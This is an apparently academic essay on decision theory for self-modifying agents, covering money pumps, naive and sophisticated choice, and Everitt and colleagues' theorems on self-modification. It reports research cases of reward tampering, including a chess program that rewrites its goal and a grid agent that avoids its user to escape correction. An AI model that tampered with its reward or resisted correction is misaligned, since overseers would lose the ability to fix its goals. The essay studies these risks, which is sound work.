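# Myopic, sophisticated and resolute choice in agents that modify themselves step by step

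## Incoherent preferences and choices made in sequence

Dynamic choice is the part of decision theory that studies agents making a series of choices, where each choice determines which ones they face next. An agent, in this literature, is anything able to deliberate and act, usually a person. Much of the field concerns agents whose preferences are incoherent. Such an agent can make a series of choices that each suit its preferences at the time, and end up with something it likes less than what it had at the start. The problem takes a new form if the agent can also change its own preferences or the way it chooses, as a computer program with access to its own source code might, because some of its choices then determine what sort of agent will make the rest.

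### Preferences, prospects and expected utility

To prefer X to Y is to find X more desirable, or more worth choosing, than Y. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers take a preference to be a judgment that explains an agent's choices. Many economists instead take it to be only a disposition to choose.

An agent compares prospects. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, defines a final outcome as a description of the world that captures everything the agent cares about, and a prospect as a probability distribution over final outcomes. A coin toss for a holiday is a prospect, and so is a guaranteed holiday, which has all the probability on one outcome.

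Expected utility theory ranks prospects by a weighted sum. Give each outcome o a number u(o), its utility, multiply that number by the probability of the outcome, and add up:

EU(X) = p₁·u(o₁) + p₂·u(o₂) + …

The agent should then prefer the prospect with the larger total. The numbers come from the agent's comparisons. Suppose someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If we assign 0 to Amsterdam and 1 to Cardiff, we must assign 3/4 to Bangkok. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, like the zero point and the size of a degree on a temperature scale.

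Not every set of preferences yields such numbers. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that preferences over lotteries fit some expected-utility function exactly when they satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two prospects, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
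- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it still does so after someone mixes the same chance of a third prospect into both.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some lottery between X and Z is better than Y by its lights, and some other lottery between them is worse.

Philosophers disagree about whether rationality requires all four. Many reject completeness because they think rationality governs the judgments an agent holds but does not require the agent to have a judgment about everything. Some also doubt continuity. Someone may prefer two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, yet refuse to accept any chance of death, however small, to get the second bar. The usual reply is that people routinely accept a tiny risk of death for a modest reward, as when they cross the street to pick up a $10 bill.

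### Four kinds of incoherence

Here, preferences are incoherent if no single expected-utility function, held fixed over time, can represent them. This definition leaves open whether an agent with such preferences is irrational. Four kinds of incoherence matter most when choices are made in sequence.

Preferences can form a cycle. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), Jay is choosing among a stimulating job that pays badly (A), a fairly stimulating job with decent pay (B) and a dull job that pays very well (C). He prefers A to B and B to C, because each time the difference in pay seems too small to justify giving up the more interesting work. But he prefers C to A, because the difference in pay between them is large. A utility function representing these preferences would need u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), which no numbers satisfy.

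Preferences can also have gaps. Kay has no preference between a six-day beach holiday with her children and a two-month painting course. If she were indifferent between them, adding a seventh day at the beach would make her prefer the holiday. But although she prefers seven days to six, she still has no preference between seven days and the course. This insensitivity to a small improvement distinguishes a gap from a tie. As far as her preferences go, Kay may take either option.

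Violations of independence are harder to spot, since each preference looks reasonable alone. The best-known case is due to the French economist Maurice Allais. Many people prefer $1 million for certain to a lottery with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Write u(0), u(1) and u(5) for the utilities of the three prizes. Take away from both sides of the first comparison the 89% chance of $1 million that the two options share, and it becomes

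0.11·u(1) > 0.10·u(5) + 0.01·u(0).

The options in the second comparison share an 89% chance of nothing. Removing it leaves the same inequality with the sign reversed, so the two preferences cannot come from one utility function. Still, many people find the reasoning behind them (why risk a certain million?) sensible.

The last kind appears only over time. A person looking a year ahead may prefer a larger, later reward to a smaller, earlier one, then switch when the smaller reward is close. For example, a saver may always intend to start a pension next month, but each month prefer one more small indulgence. At any given moment, this person's preferences may satisfy all four axioms. But the function that fits the preferences in January does not fit them in December, so the definition of incoherence has to include the words "held fixed over time".

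### Decision trees, plans and separability

Decision theorists draw a series of choices as a tree. Squares mark the agent's choices (choice nodes), circles mark chance events, and the branches end in final outcomes. The standard example is Ulysses, who must sail past the Sirens. At the first node, he can have his crew tie him to the mast, and he then gets home a little humiliated, with no further choices to make. If he sails unbound instead, he reaches a second node, within earshot of the song, where he either sails on or stays on the island for good.

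A plan specifies what to choose at every node the agent may reach while following it. Ulysses has three: be tied up, sail free and go home, or sail free and stay. Each plan yields a prospect, so he can rank plans as he ranks prospects, and before he sets out he likes "sail free and go home" best and "sail free and stay" least. But the song will change what he wants, so what is open to him depends on how he reads the tree. If every plan in it counts as an option, he can sail free and go home, but if he goes node by node and predicts his own choices, he will find that he would stay once he reached the second node.

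According to a principle called separability, what is rational at a node depends only on what the agent can still reach from it. An earlier plan therefore carries no weight merely because the agent once adopted it. Gustafsson accepts this principle. Much of the case for it is the familiar argument against honoring sunk costs, since the agent cannot recover an option it has already passed up. The past can still matter under separability, because final outcomes include everything the agent cares about. If the agent minds breaking a promise, an outcome in which it breaks one is worse, and that difference still lies ahead of it at the node. Some defenders of resolute choice reject separability because it gives earlier plans no weight of their own.

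### The standard money pump

The classic argument that incoherence is a defect uses a decision tree with three offers. Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes gave the first such example in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value* (1955), crediting it to Norman Dalkey. In Gustafsson's retelling, a dean has contracts for a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate's preferences among them form a cycle. For a $20 bribe each time, the dean swaps the candidate's contract for one the candidate prefers. After three swaps, the candidate has the original contract again and is $60 poorer.

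The standard version needs only one payment. The agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and starts with A. Let A⁻ be A minus a sum of money so small that the agent still prefers A⁻ to B. Such a sum should exist, since an agent that prefers A to B must do so by some margin.

| Offer | The agent has | It can swap this for | It accepts because it prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C | C to A |
| 2 | C | B | B to C |
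| 3 | B | A⁻ | A⁻ to B |

The agent finishes with A⁻. Had it refused every offer, it would have kept A and the money.

Gustafsson thinks it does not matter whether anyone with cyclic preferences ever meets such an exploiter. His argument starts from the premise that it is irrational to pay knowingly for what one could have kept for free. If certain preferences would force an agent to do that in some possible situation, the preferences are at fault, because an agent's rationality should not depend on what others happen to offer it. He offers arguments of this form for completeness, transitivity and independence, and something close to one for continuity.

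The three-offer version does not get Gustafsson that far. It exploits an agent that considers each offer in isolation, but an agent that knew the whole series in advance could see where it led and stop early, so Gustafsson goes on to build other pumps that work against agents with foresight. The loss also doesn't depend on an exploiter. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man attached to a device with 1,001 settings, each of which delivers slightly more electric current than the one before. Once a week he may go up one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never permanently go back down. He cannot feel the difference between neighboring settings, so he always prefers to go up. If he always does, he ends up in such agony that he would give back the whole fortune to escape it. A long run of small, irreversible steps is enough to cause the loss, and an agent that modifies itself might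 take such steps.

An obvious response is that anyone who noticed the losses would drop the cyclic preferences. Gustafsson replies that this concedes his point, because an agent that has to give up its preferences to escape the pump has not vindicated them. His own trees hold preferences constant throughout. That is reasonable for asking whether cyclic preferences are rational, but it leaves open what a cyclic agent would do if it had the option of changing its preferences, and whether that change would look like an improvement to the agent as it is now.

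### When the choice is about the chooser

Self-modification is an act by which an agent changes its own design, meaning its preferences together with the rule by which it chooses. The design in force afterwards, which makes the later choices, is its successor. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, give the idea a precise form. A policy is a rule that takes everything the agent has done and observed so far and returns its next action. In their model the action at time t has two parts,

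aₜ = (ǎₜ, πₜ₊₁),

where ǎₜ acts on the outside world and πₜ₊₁ is the policy that will choose at the next step. The original policy, π₁, picks only the first action. That action installs π₂, which picks the second, and so on. An agent leaves itself alone by selecting the policy it already has. In a parallel model the agent selects its next utility function, and its behavior changes as a result.

Ordinary learning does not count as self-modification here, since one unchanged policy can prescribe different actions after different experiences. A Mars rover that damages its computer by driving into a rock does modify itself, though unintentionally. The Gödel machine, a theoretical design by Jürgen Schmidhuber, also modifies itself. It can rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite will raise its expected utility. Everitt and colleagues also describe a chess program that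 finds a bug in its text interface and uses it to replace its goal with a function that always returns 1. The program then satisfies its new goal perfectly but no longer tries to win.

The chess program shows why it matters which preferences an agent uses to score outcomes. Everitt and colleagues conclude that self-modification is harmless only if the agent anticipates the effects of a rewrite and evaluates the future by its current utility function. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) similarly concluded that an agent that rewrites itself only for a strict gain in value never changes its utility function. The intuition is that a successor is more likely to achieve the agent's current goal if it pursues that goal than if it pursues another.

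But these results assume an agent that evaluates designs with a single utility function, which an incoherent agent lacks. An incoherent agent must use its present preferences to judge the designs that will choose in its place, so the flaws in those preferences carry over into its judgment. If Jay could turn himself into someone firmly set on one of the three jobs, his ranking of the possible successors would be cyclic in the same way as his ranking of the jobs. And if he can modify himself more than once, whatever he becomes after the first change will judge the second.

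What an agent does depends on how it handles a series of choices, and decision theory has four main models of this. A myopic agent treats each choice as if it were the only one it would ever make. A naive agent starts whichever plan now looks best, without asking whether it will keep to it. A sophisticated agent predicts its later choices and works backwards from them to the present one. A resolute agent adopts a plan and keeps to it, even at nodes where it would have chosen differently without the plan.

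## Who evaluates and who chooses when an agent can rewrite itself

Gustafsson uses the constant preferences in his decision trees to answer one defense of cyclic preferences. The philosopher Brian Hedden had compared an agent caught in a money pump to the players in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect, and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. If this doesn't make the players irrational, the defense goes, a similar loss shouldn't count against a single agent. Gustafsson answers that the players end up worse off because their preferences differ. The agent at node 1 of his trees has the same preferences as the agent at node 3, so the two should be able to coordinate.

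If an agent that can rewrite itself installs a new design at node 1, it may have different preferences at node 2, and these may conflict with the old ones as sharply as the preferences of two players in a game. Unlike an ordinary decision tree, a model of this agent must therefore specify both which preferences the agent uses to evaluate the future and which rule it expects to make the later choices. For example, before he sails, Ulysses could evaluate the voyage by what he wants now or by what he will want when he hears the Sirens. Separately, he could expect to choose at the island as he would choose today or as the song will make him choose.

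### Actions that carry the next policy

Everitt and colleagues worked out what follows from different answers. Their agent acts in steps. At each step it takes an action and receives a percept, which is whatever it then observes. The record of actions and percepts so far is its history, h. The agent has a belief, which gives every possible percept some probability above zero, and a utility function u, which gives each history a number between 0 and 1. A discount factor γ, also between 0 and 1, makes later utility count for less. If h₁ is the history after the first step, h₂ the history after the second and so on, the total is

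u(h₁) + γ·u(h₂) + γ²·u(h₃) + …

The total can never exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 if γ is 0.9.

In the policy version of the model, each action also installs the next policy, πₜ₊₁. In the utility version, it installs the next utility function, uₜ₊₁, and the agent then follows a policy that is optimal for that function. The agent can choose almost any successor at any time. (Some policies have to stay out of reach, because if every policy could select every other policy, the set of policies would have to be larger than itself.) This deliberately exaggerates what a real agent could do, because if an agent with such freedom has no reason to make a harmful rewrite, a weaker agent should have none either.

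An assumption that Everitt and colleagues call modification-independence matters a good deal for what follows. The utility function may score only what happens in the world, not a rewrite as such, and the percepts the agent expects do not depend on its internals. They could have made the agent safe by penalizing every self-modification. But some rewrites are useful, such as one that speeds up the agent's computations without changing its behavior, and it would be hard to write a penalty that spared only those.

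### Three ways of valuing the future

Q(h, a) is the expected value of taking action a after history h, and V(h; π) is the expected value of being at h when policy π determines the next action. h′ is the history after the agent has acted and seen the next percept, and E is the average over percepts, weighted by their probabilities. Everitt and colleagues compare three ways an agent at time t might value an action at the current or a later step k.

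Hedonistic: Q(h, aₖ) = E[uₖ₊₁(h′) + γ·V(h′; π)]

Ignorant: Qₜ(h, aₖ) = E[uₜ(h′) + γ·Vₜ(h′; π)]

Realistic: Qₜ(h, aₖ) = E[uₜ(h′) + γ·Vₜ(h′; πₖ₊₁)]

The formulas differ in two places. The subscript on u indicates which utility function is used to score the future. The policy after the semicolon is the rule the agent expects to govern future actions.

| Value function | Utility function that scores the future | Policy the agent expects to act | Attitude to self-modification | Main risk |
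|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Whichever is in force at the time | The present one, though expecting the later ones makes no difference | Seeks it | Caring only about its own survival |
| Ignorant | The present one | The present one | Indifferent | Damaging itself by accident |
| Realistic | The present one | The successor | Avoids it unless it is harmless | Resisting changes its designers want |

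*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) develops the same ideas and gives an example that separates the three. An agent on a small grid pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its designers want diamonds, but its reward function initially rewards rocks by mistake. If the agent walks past the user, the user corrects the mistake. The agent can also flip the reward function's settings itself by standing on certain tiles.

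A hedonistic agent maximizes the reward it will observe, whatever function produces it, so it sets both rewards to +1 and collects everything. A realistic agent scores the future by its current function. It foresees that a corrected successor would stop gathering rocks, so it keeps away from the user. An agent that also uses its current function, but plans as if it will stay in control throughout, has no reason to avoid the user or change the reward settings. It gets corrected along the way and ends up gathering diamonds, as its designers intended. Designers would therefore sometimes prefer an agent that plans without accounting for its successors.

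### What the theorems prove

Each value function has its own theorem, and Theorem 14 covers hedonistic agents. If the agent replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1, and keeps that function from then on, every future step scores 1 and the discounted total is 1/(1 − γ). No policy can score more, so this one is optimal. The proof puts no condition on what the agent does in the world, so after the replacement it may do anything. The chess program that replaced its goal was a hedonistic agent in this sense.

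By Theorem 15, two policies that differ only in the successor they install at one step have the same ignorant value. The successor makes no difference because the formula computes later actions from π, the agent's present policy, and by modification-independence neither the percepts nor the utilities depend on the rewrite. An ignorant agent is therefore indifferent among all its possible successors. It might leave itself unmodified for years, or it might, while trying to do something else, install a policy that wrecks its hardware.

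Theorem 16 is the main result. Suppose the agent's first policy, π₁, is optimal by the realistic value function with utility function u₁. Then at every later step t, whatever percepts have arrived,

Q₁(h, πₜ(h)) = Q₁(h, π₁(h)).

In words, the policy in force at time t may be new, but its action has exactly the same value under the original utility function as the action the original policy would have taken.

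The proof is by induction. The first policy acts optimally by assumption. Suppose the policy at time t also acts optimally by Q₁, but its action installs a successor that would choose badly after some percept. Every percept has nonzero probability, so the bad choice lowers the average. For example, suppose two percepts are equally likely, and π₁ would get 8 after either, while the successor would get 8 after one and 3 after the other. Installing the successor is then worth 5.5, and installing π₁ is worth 8. The action that installs the successor was therefore not optimal, which contradicts the supposition. So the next policy must also act optimally by Q₁, and the same argument applies to every later policy.

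Everitt and colleagues also have to show that past rewrites don't affect the value of acting optimally from now on. They do this by proving that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself and does not depend on earlier modifications. Since all optimal policies have the same value, that value can depend only on what has happened in the world.

The theorem is stronger than Hibbard's earlier result, which covered agents that rewrite themselves only for a strict gain. A realistic agent may break ties arbitrarily, so it may rewrite itself constantly as long as it loses nothing it values. But the guarantee holds only for histories that the agent's own choices can produce, so a successor could have terrible instructions for situations it will never reach.

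Everitt and colleagues concede that the good performance of realistic agents is "nearly tautological", because they measure performance by the same quantity that these agents maximize. The theorem adds that the agents' successors are also safe, but only with respect to u₁. If the designers chose the wrong utility function, the agent will resist their attempts to fix it.

A realistic agent must also know what its successor will do, which is hard. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proved that no checking procedure that always finishes can approve every real improvement to a program and reject everything else. The proof constructs a program that runs the checker on itself, then performs badly if the checker approves it and well if the checker rejects it. A checker can succeed if it tests a finite number of candidates for a limited time, but it then certifies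 improvement only on that limited test. A chain of approved updates can therefore raise the test score at every round while true performance falls. The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) treats results of this family as conditional on their assumptions. One of these assumptions is perfect optimization, and *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) showed that Theorem 16 fails without it.

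### The match with naive and sophisticated choice

The ignorant value function comes close to naive choice. In both, the agent ranks futures by its present preferences and assumes that it will carry out its plan with those preferences intact. The fit isn't exact, though. An agent may be ignorant because it has no idea that it can modify itself. A naive agent can know the whole tree and merely fail to ask whether it will keep to its plan. (Everitt and colleagues allow that an agent with an accurate picture of self-modification could still use the ignorant value function.)

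Ignorant and naive agents differ more in how they treat the rewrites themselves. By Theorem 15, an ignorant agent doesn't care which successor it installs, but a naive agent may care very much. If a tree's branches end with different designs permanently in charge, a naive agent can prefer some of these endings to others and plan accordingly. It overlooks only what the intermediate designs would choose.

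Realistic valuation resembles sophisticated choice. The agent scores the future by its present preferences and expects later actions to be those the later chooser will actually take. Economists have long modelled people with changing tastes this way. In *Equilibrium policies when preferences are time inconsistent* (2008), a consumer cannot bind her later selves to the plan she likes best, so the best she can do is guess what they will do and adjust her own consumption to it. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (2023) models a single agent as a game with a separate player for every time step. A solution is a set of policies such that, from any step onwards, no player could do better by changing its own policy alone.

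This match is loose too. Backward induction starts from a last node, but the agents in Everitt and colleagues' model never reach one. More importantly, a sophisticated agent has to accept its successors as they are. In the policy version of the model, the agent can choose a successor that will do whatever the agent now wants after every later history, so it has hardly anything left to predict. It has to predict its successors' behavior again when it has only a few to choose from.

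Hedonistic agents have no counterpart among the four models of choice, because in none of them does the agent count becoming easier to please as a gain. Myopic choice has no counterpart among the value functions. A myopic agent ignores the choices between now and the final outcome but can still care greatly about that outcome, so it differs from an agent with γ close to 0. Resolute choice has no counterpart among the value functions either, because the successors of a realistic agent never have a reason to depart from the original plan (Theorem 16), so the agent needs no resolve.

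### Why the proof needs a single utility function

Every step of the induction behind Theorem 16 uses the same function, Q₁, built from the same utility function, u₁, so the optimality of one policy passes to the next. An incoherent agent has no such function, and the proof fails in a different place for each kind of incoherence.

The process cannot start if the agent's preferences are cyclic, because the first policy has to choose an action at least as good as every alternative. If the agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, none of the three qualifies, because the agent prefers another action to each of them.

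An agent with gaps in its preferences may install a successor that it considers neither better nor worse than its current version, later do so again, and end up with one it considers worse than the version it started with. This can happen because "neither better nor worse", unlike "equally good", does not carry over from one step to the next.

The averaging can fail when preferences violate independence. In the example with two percepts, a successor that did worse after one percept and no better after the other was bound to be worse overall. This need not hold for an agent with the preferences Allais described. Suppose there is an 89% chance of getting nothing, and in the remaining 11% of cases a successor will choose between $1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10/11 chance of $5 million. Within that 11% branch, the certain million may seem better. But over the whole prospect, taking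 the million gives an 11% chance of $1 million, while gambling gives a 10% chance of $5 million, which the agent prefers. So the agent has reason to install a successor that gambles, even if it would rank the certain million higher when considering that branch alone.

The last case is an agent whose preferences shift over time. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) identifies exactly when discounting causes this. Suppose an agent at time k multiplies a reward at time t by a weight that can depend on both k and t. The agent will stick to its plans in every possible environment if and only if its later weights are the original ones multiplied by a constant. Exponential discounting, which Everitt and colleagues use, meets this condition because each day always counts γ times as much as the day before it. Hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward t days away has weight 1/(1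 + t), does not, because the ratio between two days' weights changes as the days get closer. The weights for Tuesday and Wednesday are 1/2 and 1/3 on Monday, a ratio of 3 to 2, but 1 and 1/2 on Tuesday, a ratio of 2 to 1.

An agent that remakes its plan at every step can end up with no reward at all. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that cares only about the present step and the next one. At each step it can collect a reward or move to a place where the reward is slightly larger. The rewards are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. The agent plans to move once more and then collect, but it makes the same plan again at the next step, so it never collects anything.

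Agents like this do not satisfy the premise of Theorem 16. The theorem requires a first policy whose later choices are also optimal by the first evaluation, but a policy that reweighs its rewards every day makes later choices that are not optimal by that evaluation.

This removes the usual reason for thinking that an incoherent agent won't rewrite itself, but it doesn't prove that the agent will. Some agents with changing tastes still behave as if their tastes were constant. Selden and Wei, in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, give conditions under which naive and sophisticated choice lead to the same consumption plan and an unchanging utility function can represent it. In other cases, what the agent does depends on its model of choice, and three small decision problems are enough to distinguish the models.

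### Three Offers

This problem adapts the Upfront Money Pump, which Gustafsson and Wlodek Rabinowicz designed to work against agents with foresight. In the original, an exploiter offers to trade goods, and the agent pays at the beginning. Here the goods are designs. The agent has design A, and its preferences are cyclic, since it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

Such a cycle could arise in an ordinary way, for example in a program that compares versions of itself on speed, accuracy and running cost, and prefers whichever wins on two of the three. Suppose the versions rank as follows.

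| Version | Speed | Accuracy | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Best | Second | Worst |
| B | Second | Worst | Best |
| C | Worst | Best | Second |

A beats B on speed and accuracy, B beats C on speed and cost, and C beats A on accuracy and cost.

The agent gets up to three offers and knows the whole series in advance. The first offer is a lock, a self-modification that removes the ability to make later ones. For a small fee, the agent can lock design A. The resulting outcome, A⁻, is worse than A because of the fee, and worse than C, but better than B.

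| Offer | If the agent accepts | If it declines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It pays the fee and locks A (A⁻) | It gets offer 2 |
| 2 | It becomes B | It gets offer 3 |
| 3 | It becomes C | It keeps A and pays nothing |

Accepting any change ends the series, so the same design makes every choice in the tree, as in Gustafsson's original. The agent can keep A without loss by declining three times.

### Two-Step Rewrite

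In this constructed problem the chooser does change. An agent with design D0 can stay as it is or become D1. If it becomes D1, then D1 can stay as it is or become D2. D0 assigns these utilities to the possible endings:

- D1 in charge for good: 6
- D0 in charge for good: 5
- D2 in charge for good: 2

D1, once in force, prefers becoming D2 to remaining D1.

Suppose D0 is a careful scheduling program. D1 does the same work but puts more weight on speed, and is slightly better by D0's standards. D2 values only speed and makes many mistakes, but D1 finds it attractive because D1 values speed more than D0 does. In keeping with modification-independence, the numbers measure what would happen in the world under each design, and D0 has no preference about being replaced in itself.

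D0 and D1 may each have coherent preferences, so the incoherence here appears only over time. Everitt and colleagues assume an unlimited choice of successors, which would let D0 install a policy that worked exactly like D1 but never modified itself again. Here that successor is unavailable, so D0 must either remain D0 or accept D1, which prefers D2.

### Tuesday or Wednesday

*An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (Miller and Yampolskiy, 2019) describes an agent that multiplies the value of a reward t days away by 1/(1 + t). On Tuesday it will choose between a reward of 16 that day and a reward of 30 on Wednesday. On Monday, the 16 is worth 16/2 = 8 to it and the 30 is worth 30/3 = 10, so it hopes it will wait. On Tuesday, the 16 is worth 16 and the 30 is worth 30/2 = 15, so it now prefers the 16.

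Miller and Yampolskiy also describe a rewrite that would remove the conflict. The agent changes its discounting to 1/(1 + t + m), where m is the number of days since the rewrite. Its later selves then give every reward the weight it would have had on the day of the rewrite. In the combined problem, adapted from theirs, the agent can make this rewrite without penalty on Monday, before it faces the choice on Tuesday.

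| | 16 on Tuesday | 30 on Wednesday |
|---|---|---|
| Value on Monday | 8 | 10 |
| Value on Tuesday without the rewrite | 16 | 15 |
| Value on Tuesday after the rewrite | 8 | 10 |

The agent can take either payment on Tuesday whether or not it has rewritten itself. The rewrite changes only the weights it will use to choose between them.

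## Myopic and naive choice: rewriting oneself without predicting one's later choices

Myopic and naive agents both choose without considering what their successors will do. Gustafsson describes a myopic agent as assessing each choice in isolation. When offered a trade, it compares what it would have after accepting with what it has now, and takes whichever it prefers.

A naive agent looks further ahead than a myopic one. It lists every plan it could still follow, works out the prospect of each, and identifies the prospects it would be willing to choose if it could pick directly among them all. It then takes the next step of a plan that leads to one of those prospects. At the following node it repeats the process with the plans that remain and the preferences it has by then.

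A naive agent looks to the end of the tree, so it will accept a detour that a myopic agent refuses. In a version of Two-Step Rewrite with different numbers, D0 still assigns 5 to staying as it is, but assigns 4 to D1 being in charge for good and 8 to D2. A myopic D0 compares 4 with 5 and stays as it is. A naive D0 becomes D1 in order to reach D2. This works because D1 wants to become D2, but the naive D0 never checked that, and would have become D1 even if D1 had been certain to go no further.

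Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, pin the mistake down to one term in a formula. Their agent discounts hyperbolically, and the value it gives to action a in state s, seen from d steps away, is

EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a)/(1 + k·d) + E[EU(s′, a′, d + 1)]

Here k controls how steeply the agent discounts, s′ is the next state, and a′ is the action the agent expects to take there. The delay d is 0 when the agent acts. Naive and sophisticated agents differ only in the delay they use to predict a′. A naive agent uses d + 1, so it assumes its later self will value the rewards as it values them now. A sophisticated agent uses 0, the delay it will actually use when it reaches s′.

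In their example, Alice sets off along the shortest route to a vegetarian cafe, passes a donut shop on the way, and goes in. If she had simply wanted a donut, she could have gone to another branch nearer her starting point. Evans and colleagues ran an experiment with 120 people who had already seen evidence that the walker preferred the cafe. Those who saw Alice's route rated giving in to temptation as the most plausible explanation.

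### Choosing from a cycle

Cyclic preferences leave a naive agent with no best plan. The obvious rule, which Gustafsson calls the Maximization Rule, permits a prospect only if the agent prefers no other available prospect to it. In Three Offers, this rule excludes all four endings (A⁻, A, B and C), so we need another rule to work out what a naive agent does.

Gustafsson uses the Uncovered-Choice Rule, which he credits to Schwartz. An option Y covers an option X if the agent prefers Y to X and to everything it prefers X to. The rule forbids any option that another available option covers, and permits the rest.

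| Outcome | The agent prefers it to | The agent prefers these to it | Covered by |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, A⁻ | C | Nothing |
| B | C | A, A⁻ | Nothing |
| C | A, A⁻ | B | Nothing |
| A⁻ | B | A, C | A |

A loses to C, for instance, but A beats B and C does not, so C doesn't cover A. The rule excludes only A⁻.

This result depends on the choice rule. Schwartz earlier proposed looking for a smallest group of options such that the agent prefers nothing outside the group to anything in it. A group containing A must also contain C, which the agent prefers to A, then B, which it prefers to C, and then A⁻, which it prefers to B. Under that rule, a naive agent could therefore pay to lock a design it could have kept for free. The analysis below uses the Uncovered-Choice Rule.

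### Solving the three problems

In Three Offers, the myopic agent declines the lock because A⁻ is A with a fee attached. It declines the second offer because it prefers A, its original design, to B, and accepts the third because it prefers C to A. It ends as C without paying anything, but only by luck, since the same agent loses money in the standard money pump.

The naive agent also declines the lock, because every plan that leads to A, B or C starts by declining it. At the second offer, it can reach any of the three, and none covers another. It may therefore become B, or decline with a plan to become C or keep A. If it declines, only A and C are left at the third offer. A no longer beats anything available, so C covers A and the agent becomes C. At the first two offers, the agent can plan to keep A, but it will never carry out that plan. If it became B, it did worse by its own preferences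 than if it had paid for the lock, because it prefers A⁻ to B.

The same shift in what is available makes naive agents vulnerable to the standard money pump. Suppose the pump's three offers are designs, and every version of the agent ranks the versions alike, as the program that compared speed, accuracy and running cost might. Starting as A, a naive agent may plan to become C, then B, and stop there. Once it is B, it is offered A⁻. At the start A covered A⁻, but A is no longer available and the agent prefers A⁻ to B, so it accepts and ends up worse off than if it had stayed A. Gustafsson notes that the rule permits the first two trades but doesn't require them. Still, naive choice doesn't protect an agent with cyclic preferences from the pump.

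Both agents do badly in Two-Step Rewrite. A myopic D0 compares 6 with 5 and becomes D1. A naive D0 compares three plans, worth 6, 5 and 2, and also becomes D1, intending to stop there. D1 then makes the last choice in the tree, where myopic and naive choice are the same, and becomes D2. D0 values this outcome at 2 and could have had 5 by doing nothing. The naive D0 knew that the second offer was coming and that D2 was bad, so it planned to decline, but D1 would be the one making that choice.

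With k set to 1, the formula from Evans and colleagues exactly describes the naive agent's reasoning in the Tuesday or Wednesday example. On Monday the agent imagines Tuesday's choice from a day away, so it expects to wait. On Tuesday the delay is 0, so it takes the 16.

The rewrite would have prevented this. But on Monday the naive agent values both "rewrite, then wait" and "just wait" at 10, so it is indifferent to the rewrite and would refuse it if it lowered its reward even slightly. Without the rewrite, it ends up with a payment worth only 8 by Monday's measure. Neither option brings a myopic agent any reward on Monday, so if it treats Monday's choice as its only one, it has no reason to prefer either. It too takes the 16 on Tuesday, unless it happens to have made the rewrite.

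### A thousand small steps

*The puzzle of the self-torturer* (Quinn, 1990) describes a cycle with a thousand steps. Each week, a man with an electrical device may try out all the settings before deciding whether to move up, and he earns $10 million if he reaches the top. *The Problem of Self-Torture* (White, 2015) adds that the pain at the top need not be intense at any given moment to ruin the rest of his life, because it will last that long.

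A myopic self-torturer goes up one setting every week and ends at 1,000. If he faced only one such choice in his life, between two neighboring settings, taking the money would seem perfectly reasonable. White accepts this, and thinks any solution must therefore explain why it matters that the man faces a whole series of choices and knows where it leads. It can't matter to a myopic agent, because he treats each week's choice as if it were the only one.

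To work out what a naive self-torturer does, we need his preferences between settings that are further apart. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that he prefers the higher of two settings if they are at most 300 apart, and the lower one otherwise. No stopping point is best, because he prefers each setting to the one just below it, but prefers 0 to 1,000. The Uncovered-Choice Rule excludes every setting above 600. For example, he prefers 601 to the settings from 301 to 600 and from 902 to 1,000, but he prefers 0 to all of those and to 601 itself. So 0 covers 601, and likewise every higher setting. Nothing covers the settings from 0 to 600, so he may plan to stop at any of them.

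If he plans to stop at 300, then when he gets there he can still reach the settings from 300 to 1,000, and the same calculation now permits any stopping point from 300 to 900. He may stop as planned or carry on, and in a direct comparison he prefers 301 to 300. His earlier plan makes no difference to what the rule permits, though many philosophers think he ought to keep to a reasonable plan. If he reaches 700, all the remaining settings lie within 300 of each other, so he prefers the higher of any two, and the only plan the rule permits is to go all the way to 1,000. He still prefers 0 to 1,000, but he can no longer choose 0.

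The self-torturer might be able to tell neighboring settings apart indirectly, by comparing each with a third. Gustafsson points out that two cups of coffee with slightly different amounts of sugar can taste the same even though only one of them tastes noticeably different from a third cup. The self-torturer could use his weekly trials to make similar comparisons. But he could learn that two settings differ somehow without learning that the difference is worth $10,000, so it seems quite possible to me that the cycle would remain.

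### Gandhi and the pills

The self-torturer has the same preferences at the top of the dial as at the bottom, but Scott Alexander's *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012) describes a case where each step changes the agent's preferences. Gandhi would refuse $1 million to take a pill that turned him into an unstoppable murderer. Suppose he is instead offered $1 million to take a pill that makes him 1% less reluctant to kill. With 99% of his pacifism left, he is unlikely to hurt anyone, and he could give the money to charity, so he accepts and is then offered the same deal again.

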